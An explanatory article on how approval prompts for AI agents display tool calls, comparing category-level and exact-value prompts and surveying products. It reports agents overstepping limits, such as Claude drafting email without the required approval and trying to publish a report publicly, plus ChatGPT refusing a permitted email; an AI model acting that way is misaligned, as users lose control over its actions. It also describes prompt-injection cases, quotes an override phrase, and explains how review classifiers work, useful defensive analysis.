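# Approval prompts for AI agents: showing the exact recipient, address or amount versus asking for general permission

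## What an approval prompt asks and what it can show

An approval prompt is a request that a person must accept or refuse before an AI agent acts. An AI agent, in roughly the sense used in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), combines a large language model with ordinary software so that the model can use external tools. Agents search inboxes, edit files, run commands, send messages and move money. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 production systems they examined had approval prompts as of April 2026.

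The designer of an approval prompt must decide whether it names only a kind of action, such as sending email, or also shows the values the agent is about to use, such as the address, the file or the amount.

### From a request to an effect

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI agent, "Go through this quarter's supplier invoices and send our auditor a summary." *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scenario. The language model inside the agent produces only text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. A program around the model, usually called the client, turns some of that text into actions.

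The client gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it needs. The model reads the request and the list, picks a tool, and writes a tool call, which is a structured instruction containing the tool's name and a value for each input. These values are called arguments. The client passes the call to the software that runs the tool, and that software returns a result. The model reads the result and writes the next call, and so on until the task is done.

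For the bookkeeper's request, the early calls would search a folder, read the invoices and write a summary file. The last one might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "d.reyes@harlow-audit.example",
    "subject": "Q3 invoice summary",
    "attachment": "q3-invoice-summary.pdf"
  }
}
```

The layout follows *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The specification's own example is a call to a weather tool with one argument, the location "New York".

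The bookkeeper supplied none of the three values in the email call. She wrote "our auditor", which the model turned into an address, perhaps from a contact list or an old thread. The model also chose the file, since she had written only "a summary".

The approval prompt appears after the model writes the call and before the client passes it on. At that point the client has every argument, and nothing has happened yet. If the person refuses, the call goes no further and the agent can try something else. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that clients "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server" (the software that runs the tool). It leaves the design of the interface to each application.

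Not every call leads to a prompt. GitHub lets its command-line agent search and read files without approval, but requires approval before the agent edits a file or runs a destructive command, on the grounds that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do. An agent with that policy would read the bookkeeper's invoices without asking, then ask for approval before writing the summary file. If the client also required approval for outgoing messages, the agent would ask again before sending the email.

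An argument can go wrong in two ways. The model can make a mistake, such as picking the auditor the firm dropped last year or attaching the full ledger. It can also act on a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, one supplier's invoice might contain a line saying to send all invoice records to an outside address.

### Four prompts for one email

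The client now holds the call and has to show the bookkeeper something. Here are four possibilities:

1. "Allow the assistant to send email?"
2. "Send the summary to your auditor?"
3. "Send this email? To: d.reyes@harlow-audit.example. Subject: Q3 invoice summary. Attachment: q3-invoice-summary.pdf."
4. "Always allow email."

"Allow the assistant to send email?" is a category-level prompt, which names a kind of action or a tool but not the values the agent will use. "Send the summary to your auditor?" is a paraphrase, the agent's own description of the pending action rather than text from the tool call. The version with the address, subject and file name is a literal-value prompt, which displays the exact arguments of the pending call. "Always allow email" offers a standing permission, an approval that also covers later actions. In products, it is usually a button next to another prompt.

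It is tempting to line these up on one scale from vague to precise. That doesn't work, because they differ in three separate respects.

| Prompt | How specific is it? | Where do the words come from? | How long does a yes last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow the assistant to send email?" | A kind of action | Fixed text from the product's designers | The prompt leaves this open |
| "Send the summary to your auditor?" | One action, loosely described | The agent | Once, by implication |
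| Recipient, subject and attachment | One action, exactly | The tool call | Once, by implication |
| "Always allow email" | A kind of action | Fixed text from the product's designers | Until someone revokes it |

### How specific the prompt is

How specific a prompt is depends on what it shows the person, not on how often the client asks. A client could stop at every email and each time show only "Allow the assistant to send email?" The bookkeeper's yes would then release one email, but she couldn't see which one. Wang and colleagues found that some products ask again at each call, but about the tool in general rather than the literal command. In the barest cases they describe, the prompt amounts to "Allow this action?" with no context.

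A prompt can also be partly literal, showing the recipient but not the attachment. In the bookkeeper's example, such a prompt could reveal a wrong auditor but not a wrong file, so "shows the details" is too vague a description unless it is clear which arguments are included.

What a prompt shows also limits what a person can do besides saying yes or no. Wang and colleagues mention LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets the person edit the arguments before approving them. That option makes little sense under a category-level prompt, which shows no arguments to edit. Other systems show the arguments but don't let the person change them. The usual confirmations in Copilot sessions work this way, and Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* instructs users to skip a wrong action and tell the agent what to change.

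### Where the words come from

The person reading an approval prompt usually can't tell who or what wrote it. The prompt is most clearly a paraphrase when the agent itself calls a confirmation tool. Glama's tool directory, for example, describes *show_confirmation_dialog* as a yes/no dialog with two required inputs, a title and a message. The agent writes both, and neither is technically connected to the action that follows.

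A more detailed prompt, such as "Send q3-invoice-summary.pdf to d.reyes@harlow-audit.example?", is still a paraphrase if the agent wrote it. The pending call might contain a different address because of a mistake or prompt injection. The bookkeeper couldn't tell, because the prompt would look the same as one with an address copied from the call.

The alternative is a faithful display, which trusted software generates from the tool call that will run. "Trusted" here means that the agent cannot alter what the software shows. If the address in the call changes, the address on the screen changes too. Hossain and colleagues build such a display by using a separate recorder to capture the calls the agent actually issues, with their arguments. Their interface takes the tool, the file and the recipient from that record. A prompt is fully literal-value only if it shows specific values and takes them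 from the call.

A prompt can also be accurate without being specific. For example, "The assistant wants to use send_email" copies the tool's name from the call but leaves out everything else.

Many dialogs mix information from different sources. In Symposium's *Tool Use Authorization*, design notes for software that connects agents to a code editor, the approval request can include a readable title, a kind of action (read, edit, execute) and the raw arguments, and a designer could show the person any or all of these. Some of the text may also come from the outside developer who made the tool and described what it does, so a prompt with none of the agent's wording can still depend on a third party's. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

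Even with a faithful display, the agent might issue a slightly different call after the person approves, for example with another attachment. Preventing this requires binding, a technical guarantee that an approval is valid only for the exact call that was approved. If the attachment changes, the client has to ask again. Faithful display and binding are independent, since a client could bind an approval to a call it never displayed, or display a call accurately and then let a different one run.

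### How long the approval lasts

Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists the usual options for its agent: allow this single call, allow the tool for the rest of the chat, always allow it on this machine, or reject. The two middle options are standing permissions of different lengths. A category-level prompt often doesn't show which option the person is choosing. "Allow the assistant to send email?" could mean this email, every email this afternoon, or every email from now on.

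How long an approval lasts is a separate choice from what the prompt displays. In the code editor that Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes, the dialog shows the exact command the agent would run, and a dropdown next to it sets how broadly the approval applies. Suppose the bookkeeper sees the full literal-value prompt, with recipient, subject and attachment, and below it a button marked "Always allow email". If she checks the one address, finds it correct and presses the button, she also approves emails to every other address.

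A standing permission can be narrower than this. "Always allow email to d.reyes@harlow-audit.example" would cover later messages to the auditor and nothing else. This is a bounded permission, meaning a standing permission limited to particular values, such as one folder, one recipient or a spending cap. Zed, a code editor, lets users write patterns for commands, file paths and web addresses, then approves, blocks or asks about an action depending on which patterns match. The display and the rule that a click creates can therefore each be more or less specific.

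Even a single label can stand for different durations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, choosing "Yes, don't ask again" for a shell command permanently approves that command in that project directory, but choosing it for file edits approves them only until the session ends. Anthropic says Claude Code offers the longer-lasting options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

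People can also grant standing permissions before any prompt appears. Michael and Roesner describe a settings page in the Claude chatbot where each permission is "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Someone who picks "Always allow" for email will not normally see any of the four prompts.

### Terms for how people answer

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people face many approval prompts. It is an understandable worry with coding agents, because a single task can trigger dozens of prompts, according to Wang and colleagues.

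The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unwanted requests that people approve. If the bookkeeper approved the email call with a stranger's address in it, that would count as one unsafe approval, whichever prompt she saw. Hossain and colleagues use this rate as their main measure. They also report the share of legitimate requests that people approve, because someone could get an unsafe approval rate of zero by refusing everything.

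## Why showing the exact value is argued to be safer

The case for literal-value prompts rests on five premises:

1. The danger of an action often lies in its arguments, not in the tool.
2. The user knows what she intended, so she can spot a wrong value.
3. She can spot it only if the prompt shows it.
4. The value on the screen is the value the tool will use.
5. She reads the value and is able to judge it.

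The premises only have to hold often enough that prompts showing the exact value stop more wrong actions than prompts asking for general permission, without taking too much time or causing too many mistaken refusals. Some of the premises are close to certain, while others are guesses about how people behave.

### The tool and its arguments

The bookkeeper's email tool can send a summary to her auditor or a full ledger to a stranger, and only the arguments differ between the two calls. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) write in *Options, Not Clicks* that "tool identity is a poor proxy for security risk." In their example, a user tired of prompts picks "Always Allow" when an agent answering a product inquiry wants to search some files for pricing data. Later the agent runs the same search tool on the whole home directory, finds sensitive files and emails them out. Software that checks only the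 tool's name allows both searches. Li and colleagues are writing about standing permissions, which software checks, but a person who sees only the tool's name couldn't tell the two searches apart either.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly distinguishes two things an attacker needs: a way to influence the agent, such as text on a web page, and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. On this view, whether sending is dangerous depends on what information is sent and who receives it.

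This premise does not hold for every tool call. Few users would object to an agent using a weather tool, whatever location the agent passes to it. For other tools, even the full arguments may not show whether a call is acceptable. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article for the code editor Cursor, Gomes and McPeak point out that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another.

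### What the user knows

Even if software confirms that "d.reyes@harlow-audit.example" is a well-formed address, it can't easily check that D. Reyes is the auditor the bookkeeper meant, especially if the firm changed auditors and nobody updated the contact list.

Wang and colleagues argue that people are the only available authority on whether an action matches their goals. Instructions such as "fix this bug" leave a lot out, including information that no model could supply, however capable, such as the user's circumstances or tolerance for risk. They add that the same prompt injection could also compromise a second model used to check the first.

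That claim is probably stronger than the argument needs. Wang and colleagues themselves cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions from context with 85.1% accuracy, so software can guess much of what people want. Cursor's Auto-review relies on this, using a small model to judge whether the user's request justifies an action. Showing the exact value is useful as long as the user knows something about some values that the software doesn't, and the change of auditor is an ordinary example.

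### When a good and a bad action look the same

The premise that people can spot a wrong value only if they see it may sound obvious, and a strong form of it is easy to prove.

Suppose that a good tool call G and a bad tool call B produce exactly the same prompt text T, and that the person has no other information about which call is pending. Her decision can then depend only on T. If *a* is the chance that she approves after seeing T, then:

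P(approve | G) = P(approve | T) = P(approve | B) = *a*

She refuses the bad call and the good call with the same probability, 1 − *a*, so the prompt can't stop bad actions without stopping good ones at the same rate.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests to send email, 10 of them to a wrong address, and the prompt is always "Allow the assistant to send email?" If the user refuses half the requests, she will on average stop 5 wrong emails and 495 right ones. If she refuses one in ten, she will on average stop 1 wrong email and 99 right ones. Careful reading and expertise don't help, because the prompt is the same for both kinds of email.

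Her best policy is therefore to give the same answer every time. If one email in every hundred is wrong, she should always approve unless a wrong email does more than 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. In that case, she should always refuse. Either way, she is deciding whether the agent should have email at all, and the prompt doesn't help her judge this particular email.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested approval designs on simulated people and on language models acting as approvers. Some of the agent-written descriptions in their tests were identical, including one for an attack and one for a harmless action, and they note that no approver could tell those two actions apart from the description alone. In another test, which used a Model Context Protocol form whose text comes from the tool's server, a payment of 10 to one account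 and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. Both payments went through after an "accept". Among other properties, they require that a safe design always display different actions differently.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the person has no other information. A user who has the conversation open may already know which address the agent found. A category-level prompt can also alert the user to the wrong kind of action. If the bookkeeper had asked only for a summary file, "Allow the assistant to send email?" would be a surprise, because a correct run would never produce that prompt. The proof covers only pairs of actions that the display doesn't distinguish, such as sending the summary and sending the full ledger when the prompt leaves out the attachment.

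*The Are-You-Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, makes a more everyday version of the argument. A user who has just told an agent to send an email will answer yes to "are you sure you want to send this email?" because the question only repeats her instruction. The post recommends showing the email as the recipient will see it, with the address, subject, body and attachments.

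Standards and regulations contain the same idea. The Model Context Protocol's advice to show tool inputs is meant to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration, in which data is sent somewhere it shouldn't go. The same wording appears in the standard's first version, published in November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Kodathala and colleagues note that European rules for remote payments require the payer to see the amount and the payee while authenticating.

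### A simple model of catching a wrong value

The proof sets a limit on category-level prompts, but it doesn't establish that literal-value prompts work. For that, three things have to happen in a row:

chance of catching a wrong value = chance that the prompt faithfully shows it × chance that the person reads it × chance that she recognises it as wrong

The chance of reading is measured only over values the prompt has shown, and the chance of recognition only over values the person has read. "Faithfully" refers to the assumption that the tool will use the value on the screen, which faithful display and binding are meant to ensure.

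Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt always shows the exact value, people read it half the time, and those who read it recognise a wrong value 60% of the time. The chance of catching a wrong value is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A category-level prompt never shows the value, so the chance is 0. People may still refuse some wrong actions, but only at the same rate as right ones.

All three terms have to describe cases where the value is wrong, which can be very different from the average case. If an agent's paraphrases are accurate 99% of the time, the first term could still be close to 0, because the 1% that are inaccurate may be the cases where the value is wrong. An agent that has confused two auditors or followed a prompt injection will probably still write "your auditor".

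An approval prompt can let more attacks through if it leaves out some of the call's arguments. In one simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, the approver sometimes missed a changed value. Showing only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% when the whole call was shown, because the shorter display omitted details such as an email's subject, body or extra recipient.

Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approvers also have rates that roughly correspond to the terms for reading and recognition. One approves without reading 30% of the time. Another misses a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign 20% of the time, and misses a plainly different domain 5% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues say they chose these rates themselves, so the simulations can work out the consequences of a given level of attention, but they aren't evidence of how attentive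 people are.

Because the terms are multiplied, a low value for any one of them limits the catch rate, however high the others are. In the invented example, using better software to raise the first term from 0.9 to 1 would increase the catch rate from 0.27 to 0.3. Getting people to read 80% of prompts instead of 50% would then increase it further, to 0.48. A designer can get the first term close to 1 with good engineering, but the other two depend on the person.

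### What the extra detail costs

Literal-value prompts take longer to answer, and they give people more reasons to refuse actions that were fine.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether adding the exact arguments to a short description slowed people down or made them less likely to approve an agent's legitimate requests. Decisions did take longer, with the median time rising from 16.3 to 23.4 seconds. Participants approved 108 of 120 legitimate requests with the arguments and 110 of 120 without them, a difference too small to mean much.

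The language models that Kodathala and colleagues tested as approvers refused no harmless requests when they saw only the agent's description, but refused 16% when they saw the full call. Of those 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text that the researchers had put in the message bodies and that the full display showed. Without those 88, the rate would have been 2%. But a person might also object to an odd-looking, irrelevant detail that a vaguer prompt would have hidden, so the way a product displays the details matters.

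In the example of 1,000 emails, 10 of them wrong, a catch rate of 0.3 means that a literal-value prompt would stop 3 wrong emails. If each prompt takes 5 seconds to read and people wrongly refuse 2% of good emails (both numbers are invented), the user would spend about 83 minutes reading and refuse about 20 good emails. To stop 3 wrong emails with a category-level prompt, the user would have to refuse 30% of all emails, including 297 good ones, so the literal-value prompt is the better filter. Whether stopping 3 wrong emails is worth 83 minutes of reading depends on what the emails contain.

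Approval fatigue probably makes people less likely to read each prompt as prompts accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 10 high-stakes actions, two with a wrong value, and 90 low-stakes actions, one with a wrong value. If it asks only about the high-stakes actions and people read half the prompts, they catch 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 wrong values on average. If it asks about all 100 and people read only a tenth, the catch rate falls from 0.3 to 1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and they catch 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. With these numbers, asking about everything catches more wrong values only if people still read over a third of the prompts.

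The main argument against asking often is that people stop reading carefully. For this reason, Gomes and McPeak say that asking too often "creates its own safety problem". They report that only about 7% of chats in Cursor's Auto-review mode are interrupted even once. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that constant approvals turn users into "OK-button machines". Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes Anthropic researchers as saying that requirements to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." In a study of how people use agents, Anthropic concludes that effective oversight will need new ways of monitoring agents after deployment and new designs for human–AI interaction.

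OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to always enable tool approvals so that users can review every operation, including reads. In ChatGPT, however, OpenAI uses a check for what it describes as rare cases where information from a conversation would go to a third party. In these cases, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action.

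The critics argue for asking less often, which is compatible with showing exact values whenever the agent does ask. Their objections don't support vaguer prompts, because a user can also suffer approval fatigue from a hundred category-level prompts, and even if she read them, she couldn't spot a wrong recipient, address or amount.

### Where the argument weakens

**The user had no particular value in mind.** Suppose a user tells an agent to "book any cheap hotel" in Lyon, and the prompt shows a name, a price and two dates. She has no intended hotel to compare the name with, but she can still check the city, the dates and whether the price counts as cheap. She may also discover a preference when she sees the choice ("not out by the airport"), so the exact values help her make a decision she had left open. She probably can't detect that the agent chose a hotel for a bad reason, such as hidden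 text on a web page steering it there, because the booking would look like any other cheap hotel booking.

Anthropic observes that agents often run into things their plan didn't cover and have to decide for themselves or ask. An approval prompt just before payment comes late for such a question. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI recommends specific instructions over vague ones such as "take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence an agent. A specific instruction also gives the user something to compare the displayed values against.

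**The recipient is right but the content is wrong.** Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. A literal-value prompt would accurately show an auditor the user has approved and an unremarkable file name.

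A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself, so showing the destination is enough for a reviewer to recognise it. Showing the destination is not enough for a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the pending action to earlier steps.

As the identical-prompt proof shows, a report.csv with totals and a report.csv with raw rows produce the same literal-value prompt, so the user will approve them at the same rate. The command `python script.py`, an example from Gomes and McPeak, has the same problem because its safety depends on the script's contents. A designer can show more, such as the file's contents, the steps that produced it, or the user's original restriction in her own words, but all of these add reading and so worsen the drawbacks described above.

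**The value means nothing to the user.** When a prompt asks a user to approve a payment of €1,200 to an account ending in 4471, she can judge the amount but probably not the account number. If she has no idea whose account it is, the recognition term is near 0 and so is the chance of catching a wrong number, even if the prompt shows it correctly and she reads it. She could compare it with the number on the invoice, but that takes more time and assumes the invoice is genuine. Shell commands cause a similar problem for people who don't use a shell.

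### When a category-level prompt is enough

Category-level prompts are quick to answer, and people can understand them without knowing what a tool call is. Sometimes they also fit the decision better. "Should this assistant be able to send email?" is a sensible question when someone first sets up an agent, because there is no pending call yet and so no arguments to show. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications make clear which tools they expose to the model, which informs users about kinds of access. If every prompt looks identical, the best policy is to always approve or always refuse, which also amounts to deciding whether the assistant should have that kind of access.

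General permission also suits actions where the exact value hardly matters. Asking a user to approve "Paris" and then "Lyon" for a weather lookup would use up attention they may need for a payment an hour later. If every action in a category is harmless or easy to undo, one approval for the whole category is reasonable, and often the agent needn't ask at all.

A permission category can be wider than its name suggests. Li and colleagues point out that a standing permission for a file tool can cover both listing files and deleting them. Someone who grants it while the agent is listing a folder may not realise that she has also agreed to deletion. A bounded permission can narrow the grant without requiring a prompt for every value. Without such a limit, a cautious user would have to decide whether she would accept the worst action in the category. She probably would for weather lookups, but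 probably not for email or payments.

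## What current AI agents show their users

Before acting, an AI agent on the market in 2026 may show its user an exact shell command, a list of websites, the words "Allow this action?" or nothing. The same product can do several of these, depending on the action and the permission mode the user has chosen.

Two studies compared products in the spring of 2026. Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of 21 systems by reviewing documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports. Michael and Roesner set up and tried five agents. Researchers can cover more products by reading documents, but they can only discover that a product behaves differently from its description by using it.

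### Approving a command without seeing it

Most of the 15 systems ask about one command or call at a time. Wang and colleagues name Claude Code, which asked about every shell command, and Manus, a general-purpose agent that works on a cloud computer and asked about every terminal command. ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, asked about every call. Other requests cover more than a single command or call. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ask the user for broader permissions when a task needs them.

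Wang and colleagues also record whether users approve the exact command or the tool in general. Users approve the exact command in Claude Code, Manus, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf. They approve the tool in LangChain and ChatGPT Actions, and a plan in Devin. Codex comes close to basing approval on the level of risk. It runs commands without asking inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and network connections they can reach, and asks only when a command would go outside those limits.

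Wang and colleagues coded what a product displays separately from what it asks users to approve, and products that seek approval for literal commands don't always show them. Claude Code shows the raw command. Manus, by default, shows a request with no context, as ChatGPT Actions do. The identical-prompt proof therefore applies to Manus, even though it asks about every command. LangChain's approvals attach to the tool, but the reviewer can see and edit the arguments.

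Some products show more than the raw command. Gemini CLI and Microsoft's Agent Framework add an explanation of why an action is risky. GitHub Copilot's agent mode starts with a summary that the user can expand. Claude Code shows a file edit as a diff, a comparison of the text before and after, and Devin does the same for its finished code. A hurried user may read an agent-written explanation or summary and skip the exact value next to it.

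Wang and colleagues complain that the fullest displays (diffs and plans) accompany the less common kinds of approval. Most prompts show a raw command on one line, which technical users can judge but other people typically can't. A raw command helps the catch rate by showing the value, but hurts it because many users wouldn't recognise a wrong one. Most people can follow a plan, but it is the agent's own description, and later calls may contain values it never mentioned.

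These placements are approximate because one researcher coded 80% of the material, with a colleague checking samples, and vendors' documents can leave out what a screen looks like. The plugin mcp-guardian appears both among the products that approve literal commands and among those that approve tools.

### Prompts that never appeared

Michael and Roesner tested the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode (which controls a browser on a remote computer), Codex, and Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent). They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the study and the desktop agents access to a local folder, then asked them to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, and again after withdrawing permission. They mainly studied who made each decision, rather than how much each dialog displayed.

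ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had the most consistent approval prompts. They appeared for every action that had a permission attached, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn them off or approve anything in advance. In agent mode, the researchers couldn't set permissions for the remote browser or approve or refuse its actions. ChatGPT could also access Gmail in this mode without the permission it needed in chat mode.

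Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the chatbot was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log entry is stronger. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July 2026, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

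A draft is a mild case because nothing leaves the account until someone sends it. But "Needs approval" is the only setting described as prompting the user, so a user who wanted a prompt every time had no way to get one.

Codex made its use of an automated reviewer clearer. The setting is visible, off by default and easy to turn off again, but it applies to every tool in the session, so a user can't let the reviewer handle file edits while she approves outgoing messages herself.

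One dialog in Claude Cowork asks for permission to delete files in the workspace folder, so the approval covers one kind of action in one place. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw this permission within the app. Starting a new task didn't cancel it, despite what the dialog's warning suggested, because the old session kept the permission and could use it again if someone reopened it.

Automated checks can also block an action that the user wants to approve. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", a common opening for a prompt injection, and ChatGPT refused. They found that commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to leave the decision to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control.

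### Commands and plans in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, by November 2026 new terminal sessions normally started in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions before they run. The older behaviour is still available as Manual mode, which users now have to choose. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It shows the raw text of commands and diffs for edits, which is close to a pure literal-value design.

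In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who chooses it after reading one exact command will no longer see most later commands. The "Always allow email" button has the same problem. Claude Code omits the option when one of the user's rules forced the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt.

In plan mode, Claude researches a task and writes a plan, which the user can change in a text editor. After approving it, she can review each edit herself or let Claude continue in auto mode. If she chooses auto mode, she has read a description of the whole job, and a model reviews the actual commands.

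Phillippi's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This could be because they read plans more carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with, or because they treat rejection as an ordinary way of asking for changes.

### Messages, purchases and data in the browser

Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's browser agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, what users see in its manual mode depends on which of two side panels they have. The older panel shows a plan listing the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take, with buttons to approve or change it. The plan paraphrases the approach, but its list of sites is more like a bounded permission, since Anthropic says Claude will use only those sites unless the user approves another.

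The newer panel, which runs as a Cowork session, skips the plan. In manual mode, it asks before each action and offers "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". The guide doesn't describe how much of the pending action the prompt shows, such as whether a request to send a message includes the recipient. The panel starts in automatic mode, where Claude reviews its own actions for safety and stops to ask only when needed.

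A permission for a whole website can be very broad. Suppose the bookkeeper uses webmail and chooses "Always allow actions on this site". Claude can then use that site to write to any email address. It still needs her explicit approval to download a file, grant an authorisation or enter potentially sensitive information into a page. Sending a message isn't on that list, so an email to the wrong auditor might go out without a prompt unless Claude treats its contents as sensitive. Anthropic advises users to stay close or return to manual approval when money, important files or messages in their name are at stake. It also sets some limits by website. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* states that Claude asks before accessing financial sites.

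Anthropic's public descriptions conflict on whether Claude will refuse to make a purchase or ask the user first. The permissions guide lists purchases and financial transactions among the actions Claude may not take in any mode. Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing, *Claude*, gives purchases as an example of an action Claude will ask about first.

ChatGPT's check on data leaving a conversation sometimes shows users the information that would be sent and asks them to confirm. This comes closer to showing exact values, because users can see which private details would leave. They couldn't see this if ChatGPT asked only for permission to open a link. But OpenAI describes these cases as rare, so most web requests would not trigger this prompt.

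### A recommendation that products can ignore

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, so the protocol's wording about approval prompts could influence many products.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) requires that servers "MUST" validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call them and sanitise what they return. For clients, the software the user interacts with, it makes only recommendations. Clients "SHOULD" show tool inputs, "prompt for user confirmation on sensitive operations" and log tool use.

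In technical standards, "should" means that developers can do otherwise if they have a good reason. A client that asks only "Allow this action?" goes against the advice but doesn't break a requirement. Showing inputs and asking for confirmation are separate recommendations, so a client could ask for confirmation without showing the inputs, or show the inputs in a scrolling log without stopping for an answer. The list also doesn't define a sensitive operation, so each vendor has to decide whether, for example, creating an email draft counts.

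Since its first version, the Model Context Protocol has recommended showing users the exact values in tool inputs. Making this a recommendation rather than a requirement was apparently deliberate.

### Why Anthropic reduced the number of prompts

Vendors can interrupt people less often without removing all checks, mainly by limiting the damage an action could do or by having software review the action.

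A sandbox limits the damage a command can do by blocking access to the internet and to any file outside one folder, so a vendor can let the command run without asking. According to Anthropic figures that Wang and colleagues cite, approving sandboxed commands automatically cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't do much for the bookkeeper's email, because the email has to leave her computer.

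Until 24 March 2026, Claude Code asked users by default about every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On that date, Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, which relies on automated review. Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and in October the company announced that most Claude apps would follow.

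This change has made one of Wang and colleagues' findings out of date. As of April, they found no production system that used a model to check an agent's actions against the user's request, and they took this as a sign that the industry had settled on human approval. Auto mode does this kind of checking, and it was already in preview when they finished their survey.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. In the design Anthropic describes, a fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons more carefully about the actions the first stage flagged.

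If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets ordinary approval prompts again. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

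Anthropic's main reason for the change is approval fatigue. By one of its counts, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Many users had also already arranged not to see prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let any Python program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Auto mode gives those users a check they didn't have before.

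Anthropic also has a commercial reason to let agents work without stopping to ask, because they can then work for hours on a large task. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to use it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that adopts auto mode.

Anthropic argues that the change also makes Claude Code safer. In a study it commissioned, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm the user hadn't asked for. The session comparison is limited evidence because a model graded the harm, every session had already been flagged, and people may choose different modes for different work.

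Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested prompt injections for Anthropic, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with both permission prompts and the extra safeguards turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves, so the result shows little about how much the automated reviewer adds.

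In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What the automated reviewer sees

Anthropic shows the classifier the exact values. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including their arguments, but not Claude's own messages, Claude's descriptions of its calls or the tools' results.

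Anthropic removed Claude's messages from the classifier's input because an agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also removed tool results, where prompt injections usually arrive, to keep hostile text away from the classifier. When Anthropic put both back in, the classifier did worse on the cases where Claude had overstepped. When it removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

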